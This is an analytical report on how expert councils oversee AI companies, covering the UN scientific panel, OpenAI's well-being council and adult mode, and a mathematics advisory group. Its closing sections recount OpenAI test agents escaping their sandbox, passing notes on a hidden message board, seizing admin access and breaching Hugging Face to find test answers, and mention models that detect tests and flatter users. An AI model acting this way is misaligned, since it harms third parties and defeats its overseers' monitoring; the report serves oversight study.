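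The panel's first brief appeared 82 days later, on 21 September. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief as an "advance unedited version", timed for the week when world leaders gather in New York. The panel thus saved time by releasing the brief before final editing, which probably harms readers less than skipping outside review would.

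All these publications followed the diplomatic calendar. The panel's report came out five days before a conference of governments, and its brief came out during the General Assembly's busiest week. The *International AI Safety Report* has also followed it. Its interim version was presented at a summit in Seoul, and its full editions appeared shortly before summits in Paris and India. Timing reports to summits gives authors an audience and a deadline they cannot easily move, but it also makes the interval between major reports depend on when governments meet, regardless of what AI companies release in the meantime.

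The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for a second conference in New York in May 2027, about ten months after its preliminary report. To warn governments about something before then, it will have to use a brief or one of its updates to the General Assembly, and its members will have to find time to write it.

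## Members, staff and access to information

A committee can meet often and still fall behind, because each meeting has room for only a few subjects. If releases arrive at a rate of r per day and the committee meets every T days, r × T releases arrive between one meeting and the next. If the members can deal with c of them at a meeting, they keep up only when:

c ≥ r × T

With 20 releases in a 90-day quarter and room for three on the agenda, the committee covers 15% of them. The other 17 go unexamined or join a queue, which would hold 68 by the end of the year. To examine all 20 at three per meeting, the committee would have to meet every 13 or 14 days.

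A committee with just enough capacity for the average rate of releases would still build up a backlog when releases cluster, as they did at the start of September 2026. It can't use spare time in a quiet August to discuss models that nobody has shown it yet.

Whether a committee can keep pace depends heavily on what it tries to cover. OpenAI's most capable public models came out a median of 56 days apart in 2026, so a quarterly council that reviewed only those models would have one or two per meeting, which fits within its three agenda items. But OpenAI's log of changes for developers had 19 entries in October. At that rate, three agenda items would cover about 5% of a quarter's changes, so someone has to choose beforehand which ones the members review.

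### How many hours there are

A committee may also have too little time to review the models on its agenda. For illustration, eight members who attend four two-hour meetings a year contribute a total of 64 person-hours. Four full-time assessors working 40 hours a week contribute 960 in six weeks, 15 times as much. If the committee divided its meeting time equally among 80 releases a year, each release would get six minutes. If each member also read for four hours before each meeting, the committee's total would rise to 192 person-hours, a fifth of what the assessors contribute in six weeks.

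Some real councils have had less time than this. If all 11 meetings of Canada's advisory council lasted 90 minutes, each member spent about 16 hours in meetings over three and a half years. That may be enough time to advise on a draft law, which mostly requires judgement the members already have, but it is far too little to test a product.

The UN's scientific panel shows how much time experts will give when the task is prestigious and the deadline is close. Yoshua Bengio, one of its two chairs, described the work at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Most members had two or three meetings a week: one of seven working groups, a weekly session of the whole panel and, towards the end, a small editorial group. They also met for three days in Madrid in April. If all 40 attended for eight hours a day, the Madrid meeting took 960 person-hours, as many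 as the four assessors work in six weeks.

Members did this work without pay. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described membership as a "non-remunerated position" lasting three years. Most members have demanding jobs elsewhere, so they probably could not keep up this pace for the whole term.

### Who does the work between meetings

The UN panel relies on unpaid members to write its reports, while the *International AI Safety Report* has had a paid writing team. The table compares both with a government institute whose staff work on AI full-time.

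| Body | Who does the work | Pay | Time | Staff and known money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 members | None | Two or three meetings a week for most members before the first report | 21 named secretariat staff; four named donors, amounts not given |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025–26 | Writers chosen by the chair | Paid through the research institute Mila | Contract of about ten months | £720,000 for writing and production; secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute |
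| UK AI Security Institute | Government staff and contractors | Paid | Full-time | One research contract alone worth up to £5.3 million over five months |

The 21 names come from the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which does not say how many of them work for the panel full-time. Nine are rapporteurs from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. Five work on fundraising, logistics or communications, and only three on editing and drafting. Those three answer to the panel on content, which protects the panel's independence but does little to speed up its work.

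The panel's funding is uncertain. In the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged outside donations. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. In June, Bengio told governments that further in-person meetings would be vital and asked them to keep funding these.

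The *International AI Safety Report* has a simpler arrangement. The British government contracted Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, to employ designers, proofreaders and the technical specialists who would write the text. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), Bengio chooses the writers, who are accountable to him, and determines the report's final scope. The award notice, Find Tender's *International Resource*, says the contract runs from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. Both Key Updates and the second full edition appeared in those ten months. Having paid writers under one editor probably explains much of that output, though outside experts also contributed.

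The UK AI Security Institute, the third body in the table, tests models before and after release, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*. Its methods include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The £5.3 million contract, listed by Contracts Finder (2025), was worth up to seven times as much as the contract for writing the *International AI Safety Report*. The US Food and Drug Administration's digital health committee, which costs about $191,000 a year, holds public discussions among experts but does hardly any testing.

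### What the members can see

A committee may have access to published research, company briefings, internal records or unreleased models. Members who see only published research can compare findings from many sources, but these are often months old, and many come from AI companies themselves.

The UN panel works mainly at this level. Its task is to synthesize existing research, and its founding resolution gives it no power to demand records or test results from companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel therefore relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. To some extent it has little choice, because few others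 can test the most advanced models. The panel says that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to do so. It could still explain how it allowed for the source of each figure, as Tucker and colleagues ask.

Company briefings can cover things that no paper contains, such as release plans and faults that staff are trying to fix. But members hear about a problem only if the company's staff know about it and decide to mention it. If staff know about 60% of the serious problems and mention half of those, the council hears about 30%. Persistent questioning might bring the figure closer to 60%, but not above it, because staff can't report problems they don't know about.

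Staff may leave things out without meaning to hide them. Someone preparing a two-hour session for eight outsiders will drop whatever seems minor or unconfirmed, and the early signs of a serious problem often seem both. In the invented example of the chatbot that recommended excessive doses of a children's painkiller, the safety manager saw the pattern on 29 March. A council that met on 20 March would have heard nothing about it, even from an honest company. At most, a member could have prompted someone to look by asking whether anyone checked medical answers in Portuguese.

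With access to complaints and conversation logs, members could find problems that the staff have missed, but they would need tools and analysts. If the eight members spent all 64 of their hours reading one conversation a minute, they would read 3,840 in a year. They would have about a 4% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000. Software can search millions of conversations, but someone has to set it up, check what it finds and protect users' privacy.

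Access to an unreleased model lets reviewers find faults before it reaches the public. However, the UN panel reports that leading systems are getting better at detecting tests and at producing misleading results, so a model may behave well for reviewers and differently in use. Reviewers may also be unable to publish what they learn, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Resident assessors, who work inside a developer for weeks or months, can get access to both internal data and models, usually under similar restrictions.

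### Missing specialists

Even with good access, members may not recognise a problem outside their own field. The UN panel's 40 members include a physicist who studies space radiation, a philosopher of technology, an expert on children's rights and a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. But none of the short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page mentions mental health or biological weapons, and only one mentions cybersecurity.

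These gaps matter for subjects the panel has already covered. Its preliminary report links chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths, and its first brief was about AI agents breaking into a company's systems. Short biographies leave out much of what people know, and the panel may consult outside experts informally. But in June, Bengio still described a regular mechanism for consulting them as a possibility.

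A smaller group will have more gaps in expertise. OpenAI's well-being council, with eight founding members, had no specialist in suicide prevention. A company could keep a longer list of specialists and call on one when their subject comes up, but someone would first have to realise that it had.

### Knowing the industry and being free of it

The people who know most about advanced AI often work for the companies that make it or depend on related funding. Four of the UN panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted in June 2026. They work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. Such members know how companies build and test models, but they probably can't tell the panel about their employers' unreleased products, which companies normally keep confidential. The panel therefore gains general knowledge of the industry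 but little early warning, and these ties raise doubts about the members' independence.

Those doubts became a public dispute in September 2026. On the 21st the panel published its brief about OpenAI's agents. Four days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Under the UN's rules for handling conflicts, candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, writes that the UN assessed these disclosures before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal, in which a member takes no part in a decision.

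An acknowledged conflict of interest that the UN has dealt with is much less worrying than a hidden one, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well the UN has dealt with it. In July, Tucker and colleagues had found no published declarations from individual members, and no published amounts or conditions for the donations. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. But the panel had no public register to point to when the accusation came.

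The brief shows little sign of leniency towards OpenAI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. But one harsh brief cannot rule out bias, because interests can also affect which subjects a panel chooses. Tucker and colleagues ask why the preliminary report gives so much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and less to the everyday harms of existing systems. They think this emphasis resembles the research agendas of some prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity.

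A scientist who has spent years studying how people might lose control of AI will tend to think the subject is important. This bias is different from a financial stake. Stockholm University's *Upholding integrity at the UN's Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals and Waste* recommends separating legitimate biases from competing financial or political interests. Excluding the scientist would also remove their expertise, so it is better to appoint others with different priorities and publish the members' disagreements.

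Other scientific bodies handle members' interests in several ways. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes declarations in a searchable database, while a standing committee reviews confidential declarations for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC adopted its conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, more than two decades after it began work (IPCC, 2024). The UN panel could reasonably set up a public database like the agency's now, since this would take few resources and would not require anyone to leave.

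Disclosure helps less when the same few people advise many institutions. According to Kahl, Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel, chairs a group that advises Canada's AI safety institute, and joined the advisory board of a British research programme, the Alignment Project. That programme awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, for a project he leads. The government says the board has no role in choosing grants, and the money goes to the organisation. Kahl accuses nobody of wrongdoing, but worries that each institution checks its own decisions and may assume that another has considered how the roles interact. An expert with five advisory roles also has less time for each, and bodies that share a member are less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

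The critics also have ties. One of Tucker's co-authors, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published their article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the end of the article, so readers can judge them. In a field this small, a committee of people with no ties would probably know too little about how companies work.

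Recusal is a workable compromise for the UN panel, since 36 members would remain if the four from technology firms stepped aside. It does not work for a council that a company appoints to advise on its own products, because every question concerns the company and a member with a conflict would have to step aside each time.

### Would more people solve the problem?

A committee that discusses everything together gains little capacity by adding members, because its meetings stay the same length. In a two-hour meeting, eight people can speak for 15 minutes each, but 40 people get only three minutes each. The UN panel increased its capacity by dividing into working groups, but it then needed a weekly meeting to coordinate them and a smaller group to make urgent editorial decisions.

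A large membership also makes agreement harder. Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, told the General Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". She described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Governments may find such a report more convincing because so many different people accept it. But a panel that waits for broad agreement is badly suited to being the first to warn of a problem, when the evidence is thin and perhaps only two members are alarmed.

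Additional staff would help more. Two full-time analysts, each working 1,600 hours a year, could spend 40 hours on every one of the 80 releases in the example and bring the council only the dozen that needed its judgement. This would largely solve the capacity problem, at a cost that is small for a big AI company. The council would then depend on the analysts to choose what it sees, so it matters who employs them. Analysts who report to the product team might leave out the same things a company briefing would.

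Neither members nor staff can make up for missing information. Analysts with no access to complaints or unreleased models could only read the same papers as everyone else more thoroughly. A council that relies on quarterly briefings would probably gain more from two analysts with access to the complaint records than from 30 extra members. The company would have to agree to that access, and it might accept the extra members more readily.

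## What happens to the advice

A company may keep developing a risky product even if its council learns of it before launch, understands the risk and objects. This happened at OpenAI in January 2026, when its well-being council opposed a plan to allow sexual conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI kept working on the plan for about two more months and then shelved it, only partly because of the council.

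### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. On 26 August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April, had sued the company for wrongful death. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch* links the council's creation to the backlash over Raine's death.

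Most of the council's eight members studied how technology affects people's minds. David Bickham and Mathilde Cerioli, for example, worked on children and adolescents, while Sara Johansen and David Mohr worked on digital mental health. The council had no suicide-prevention specialist, but OpenAI also consulted a separate network of clinicians that partly made up for this because it included people trained in crisis intervention. By June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council listed only six members. It omitted Johansen and Andrew Przybylski and gave no reason.

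A few hours after OpenAI announced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on X that "erotica for verified adults" would arrive in December, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The council had first met the week before, in a session that *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* describes as focused on the benefits of AI.

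OpenAI briefed the council on the feature, known as adult mode, in January 2026. All eight members reportedly opposed it. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to find ways to access the feature. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". Yet when the council was new, one of its members, Munmun De Choudhury, had said that for people without human connection, a bond with a machine could be better than none.

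OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead. The council gave its advice before the launch, but about three months after Altman had announced the decision. Meeting every week would not have solved this problem unless OpenAI had consulted the council before his post.

Reported figures supported the members' worry about minors. Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, but OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of checking everyone's identity. At one point the system reportedly classified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so if that rate held across the group, the system would have treated about 12 million of them as adults. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, but the figure also excludes teenagers who might borrow an adult's account.

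Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. OpenAI could have let fewer minors through by requiring stronger evidence that a user was an adult, but it would then have shut out more adults or had to ask them for identification. How many mistakes of each kind to accept depends partly on child development, a subject on which the council was well qualified to advise.

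### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". On 25 March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

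The council could not have caused the first delay, because December had passed before the January briefing. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes an engineering problem that would have slowed the project anyway. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing this was harder than its engineers expected. When they used data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.

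Some investors raised a different objection, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The company was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just listed them among its top business risks in a document for investors. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* adds that people inside the company had been debating whether to scrap the feature.

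Press coverage probably mattered less than it might seem, because the Journal reported the council's objection in March, after OpenAI had announced the second postponement. The coverage may still have helped make the postponement indefinite. None of these accounts mentions regulators ordering the company to stop, but several US states had passed or proposed laws on age checks, which made an age system that let minors through riskier for OpenAI.

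The best evidence for the council's influence is OpenAI's stated reason for shelving the feature. The company promised research on emotional attachment, the harm the council had warned about. But employees and investors were also worried about dependence, and OpenAI had good reason to prefer a scientific explanation to admitting that its filters did not work. The council probably strengthened the case of people inside the company who already wanted to stop. If the engineering had gone smoothly and investors had liked the idea, the council's objection alone would probably not have prevented the launch, since OpenAI had heard it in January and carried on.

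By September 2026 the council had got the outcome it wanted, at least for the time being. Adult mode still had no launch date that month, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users in a stricter mode automatically.

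### Fast advice on mathematics

Companies take advice more readily on how to do something they already want to do. Before launching parental controls, OpenAI consulted individual experts who later joined the council about which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI says their comments shaped the tone of the messages. A group of mathematicians had a similar experience with OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, on a larger scale and in public.

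Mathematicians were complaining about OpenAI's conduct well before the company sought their advice. On 6 August, Scientific American reported an accusation by a mathematician named Miller. Miller had co-written a 2016 paper on an argument that OpenAI's model later used in a proof about packing balls in high dimensions, and the company's paper presented the argument as new. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians eventually endorsed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

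OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August. On 8 September it published the model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced the group and reported that the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. By then, 24 days after training began, much of the work the group was to advise on already existed.

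The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine unpaid members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining an advisory board. They set up an independent group instead, with support from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and decided to publish their recommendations.

AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) eight days after the announcement, having read more than 600 replies from other mathematicians. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts a week later, on 6 October. The quarterly council in the earlier example would have taken 89 days on average to produce advice. AGMAI was faster because it had one urgent subject and didn't have to wait for a scheduled meeting.

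The table compares the main requests with what OpenAI did.

| AGMAI's request to AI companies | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Refused |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of results |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository; it says it is exploring community-hosted alternatives |
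| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Done for ten results |
| Give the time and cost of each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
| Put proofs into a form that a computer can check, where possible | Complete for 42% |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted |
| Help to pay for the work of understanding the results | Promised money for workshops, conferences and special programmes |

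By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) and *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). Leech and colleagues consider this normal for mathematics at this level.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on AGMAI's advice. That is fair as far as the format goes, but OpenAI rejected the request AGMAI had put first. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* quotes OpenAI's explanation that testing internal models on mathematics and science helps it develop tools for those fields.

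Critics thought the mathematicians had given OpenAI credibility and received little in return. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused the company of ignoring the "central premise" of the group's position and urged mathematicians to stop working with it. A reader of a blog post by Martin Hairer, one of the nine, wrote that AI companies could easily have hired mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had wanted to.

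In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) had already conceded that companies could ignore the group and would try to use its statements in their publicity. But he did not see how mathematicians could complain about bad practice after refusing to say what good practice would be. He also thought a refusal would help OpenAI portray them as out of touch.

Publishing its advice gave AGMAI some protection against being used. Its main request was at the top of a public document, so anyone could see that OpenAI had refused it, and the critics cited the request in their own statement. AGMAI did not assess the company itself. It said the mathematical community must judge how well OpenAI followed the recommendations, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам*. The well-being council's objection, by contrast, became public only through a newspaper,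 about two months after the members had made it.

### Councils that ended early

A company can also close a council whose advice it no longer wants, or whose members cause it trouble. Google announced an external AI ethics council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings for that year. It dissolved the council nine days later, before the first meeting. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, who led the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member had already declined to serve.

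The council failed because Google chose its members without first finding out whether staff would accept them, and then had no process for settling the dispute except ending the council. The council's speed and expertise had nothing to do with it. Google could have spent a month consulting people about the appointments with little disruption, since the council was only going to meet four times a year.

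Governments also close councils. The UK AI Council, an independent committee set up in 2019, had some success with slow work. In January 2021 it published a roadmap calling for a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. But the council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023, less than seven months after the launch of ChatGPT and about four months before the AI summit at Bletchley Park. By then the government was building a taskforce that could test models itself and would later become the AI Security Institute. The change was sensible for testing, but the government lost the council's experience of advising across departments just as ministers were taking far more interest in AI.

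### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee with real power over its products. It began in May 2024 as a board committee that included Altman. That September, OpenAI reorganised it without him, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders were to brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and it could delay a release until the company addressed its concerns.

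In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's authority a condition of letting OpenAI restructure its business. Under the terms, the committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it can require safety measures, up to halting a release. OpenAI would therefore find it much harder to weaken this committee than to dissolve its well-being council.

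Outsiders know very little about how the committee uses this power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays, but he would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests, but Altman's announcement of the delay did not mention the committee.

Adult mode would have been a natural subject for the committee, since Kolter had named users' mental health among its concerns. The Decoder, The Next Web and Engadget do not mention the committee in their accounts of the episode. The committee may have played no part, or it may have objected in private.

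Even a complete list of delays would not show how effective the committee is. Staff may fix weaknesses they expect the committee to ask about, so a powerful committee might never need to stop a launch and would then have the same record as a timid one. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know how long before each launch the committee saw the test results and what the company changed after its questions. OpenAI could publish both some months after a launch without revealing much of commercial value.

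### The ladder of authority

These bodies differ in what they can make a company do. The table ranks the possible powers from weakest to strongest and includes two bodies from outside AI development. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and institutional review boards approve research on human subjects in the United States.

| Power | Example | Effect on speed | Effect on the decision |
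|---|---|---|---|
| Private comment | OpenAI's well-being council | Quickest, since one member can answer a question by email | Managers can ignore it, and the public may never know |
| Published advice | AGMAI | Slower, because members must agree on a text | Outsiders can compare the company's conduct with the advice |
| Duty to reply | Meta's Oversight Board, for its policy recommendations | Gives the company a deadline, which is 60 days for Meta | The company must state its reasons |
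| Delay | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Gives reviewers time they would otherwise lack | The company has to deal with the objection before launch |
| Veto | Institutional review boards | Adds little to a power of delay | Managers cannot overrule a refusal |

OpenAI's committee is also close to the last row, since it can halt a release. The EU's scientific panel does not fit exactly into any row, because it sends its alerts to a regulator that has its own legal powers.

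Giving a council more authority can change more releases than speeding up its advice. Suppose a council hears about half of all concerning releases, advises in time on half of those, and persuades the company in a fifth of those cases. It then changes 5% of concerning releases (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2). Emergency meetings that made all its advice timely would raise this to 10%. Requiring the company to act on four out of five timely objections would instead raise it to 20%, even with the old meeting schedule.

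The power to delay a launch also improves timing, because a slow review then holds up the company instead of leaving users at risk. If reviewers need 44 days and the company gives them 14 days' notice, an advisory council delivers its opinion 30 days after the launch, and users bear the risk in the meantime. A council with the power to delay can hold the launch for those 30 days. The company then has a good reason to give 44 days' notice next time, so that the review need not delay the launch.

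A duty to reply helps only if the deadline is short enough. Sixty days is reasonable for a question about general policy, but a company launching a product in two weeks could reply after the product had reached all its users. For a planned release, the company would have to reply before the launch.

The stronger powers suit a small number of major decisions. A committee that had to approve every small update would either delay harmless ones or approve most updates without reading them. The power to delay a launch doesn't help with a fault that nobody notices until afterwards, unless the committee can also order the company to withdraw the product.

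### Why companies keep the decision

OpenAI kept responsibility for its decisions when it set up the well-being council, and AGMAI states that it has no decision-making power at any company. This arrangement makes legal sense. Families who have sued over users' deaths are suing OpenAI, not its advisers, but part-time experts with a veto might share the blame for whatever they approved, and many would refuse to serve on those terms.

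Experts in one subject may also be the wrong people to make the final choice. After the criticism of adult mode, Altman wrote that OpenAI was not the "elected moral police of the world". He wanted to "treat adult users like adults". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes his defence as defiant in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. A psychologist can estimate how many people might come to depend on an erotic chatbot, but has no special authority to say how much of that risk adults should be free to take. The argument is much weaker for children, whom the council had also warned about.

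OpenAI's managers are also unelected, and they have a financial interest in the decision. According to The Decoder, Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue. The company was weighing its own income against harm that would fall mostly on other people, and outside advice is supposed to correct for that conflict of interest.

The power to delay a release for a short, fixed period would meet some of the concerns on both sides. The well-being council could, for instance, have the right to hold a release for 30 days and publish its reasons. OpenAI could then launch anyway and would remain responsible. With adult mode, the public would have learned of the objection in January or February instead of March. The burden on OpenAI would have been very small, because its own postponements had already lasted longer than 30 days.

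## Who noticed first in recent AI failures

An expert body can't advise on a problem until somebody has noticed it. In six prominent AI failures between 2024 and 2026, company staff, users, or the victims and their families noticed the problem before any standing expert body did.

In the table, the first sign is the earliest known time that a person or an automatic alarm detected part of the problem. Recognition is when someone able to act understood the problem, and the detection lag ends there. The expert column includes only what an expert body published about the case itself.

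| Case | First occurrence | First sign | Recognition | Public disclosure | Expert body's first output | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 8 May 2026 (one log entry from 20 April) | About 26 May | 19–20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | UN panel's brief, 21 September | OpenAI staff saw early signs; Hugging Face noticed the break-in |
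| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Mid-August | Mid-August by OpenAI; 11 September by the agency | By 24 September | None known | OpenAI, while reviewing old records |
| Over-flattering GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Before launch | 27 April | 27 April | None known | OpenAI's testers, vaguely; then users |
| Death of Sewell Setzer | Before 28 February 2024 | Unclear | By 22 October 2024 | 22 October 2024 | None known | His family |
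| Death of Adam Raine | Before 11 April 2025 | Before his death, according to his parents' lawsuit | By 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | None known | Possibly OpenAI's software; then his parents |
| Grok makes sexual images of real people | Late December 2025 | Late December | Early January 2026 | Around the New Year | None known | Victims and other users |

The dates for the last four cases come from company statements, court filings and news reports from the time. How quickly a problem surfaced depended heavily on who could see it. Flattering answers and sexual images appeared on social media, where users complained within days. The agents left traces that only security staff could read, and the two boys' conversations were private.

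### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Without being told to, agents running those models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they expected to find the test answers there.

OpenAI published its chronology on 26 August in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The main account begins on 8 May, when an agent with an impossible task tried to get past the limits on its internet access. A log at the end records an earlier event, on 20 April, when an agent first left a file in a shared internal service. OpenAI recognized the problem on 19 July, 72 days after the May attempt and 90 days after the April file.

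The company had several chances to recognise the problem sooner. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop.

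Late on 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the shared service. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the messages meant. By 8 July, the agents had found another way to communicate.

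The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and on 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attacker was its own agents.

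OpenAI acted quickly once it took the problem seriously. Its staff began stopping the tests less than six hours after the alert on 19 July. Deciding faster after the alert could have saved only a few hours, while recognizing the problem earlier could have saved weeks.

The detection lag could also be put at 50 days instead of 72, because the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June knew about the message board and were able to act. If their knowledge counts as recognition, the remaining 22 days were a slow response. More importantly, those staff had no reason to think that agents passing notes might be dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks after they let the run continue.

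Internal monitoring failed in this case, but early accounts were wrong about how. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European think tank cep, concluded that the monitoring system meant to catch such activity had detected none of it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN 79*, also described the agents as collaborating unnoticed by humans. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), written with the fuller technical report available, described warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

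OpenAI's alarms worked at least some of the time, but the team that saw the messages in May, the on-call staff in June and the people who repaired the outage in July apparently never combined their observations. An outside committee would not have combined them either unless someone had sent it all three.

Hugging Face was much faster. It disclosed the break-in five days after the agents first got into its systems, so it must have noticed within that time. In July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that AI had helped the company detect the intrusion and work out what had happened. Strangers using production systems may have been easier to spot than odd behaviour in a test that was meant to involve hacking.

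### An expert report published during the incident

The UN's scientific panel published its general report on 1 July, four days after OpenAI's on-call staff decided to let the evaluation run. The panel warned of much the same problem, writing that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as quoted by the news outlet Rudaw. It also said that evidence of such cases was accumulating.

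The panel knew about the general danger and OpenAI's staff had an example of it, but neither group knew what the other knew. Meeting more often would not have changed this, because OpenAI had told the public nothing. The panel could have learned of the messages only from the company or someone who worked there.

A committee that reviews products before release might also have missed the case, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with fewer safeguards than the version sold to customers. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in began. Anyone approving that release would have wanted to know what the model was doing in tests, although OpenAI later found that its normal product setup can make such behaviour over 100 times less likely.

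### What the UN panel's brief added

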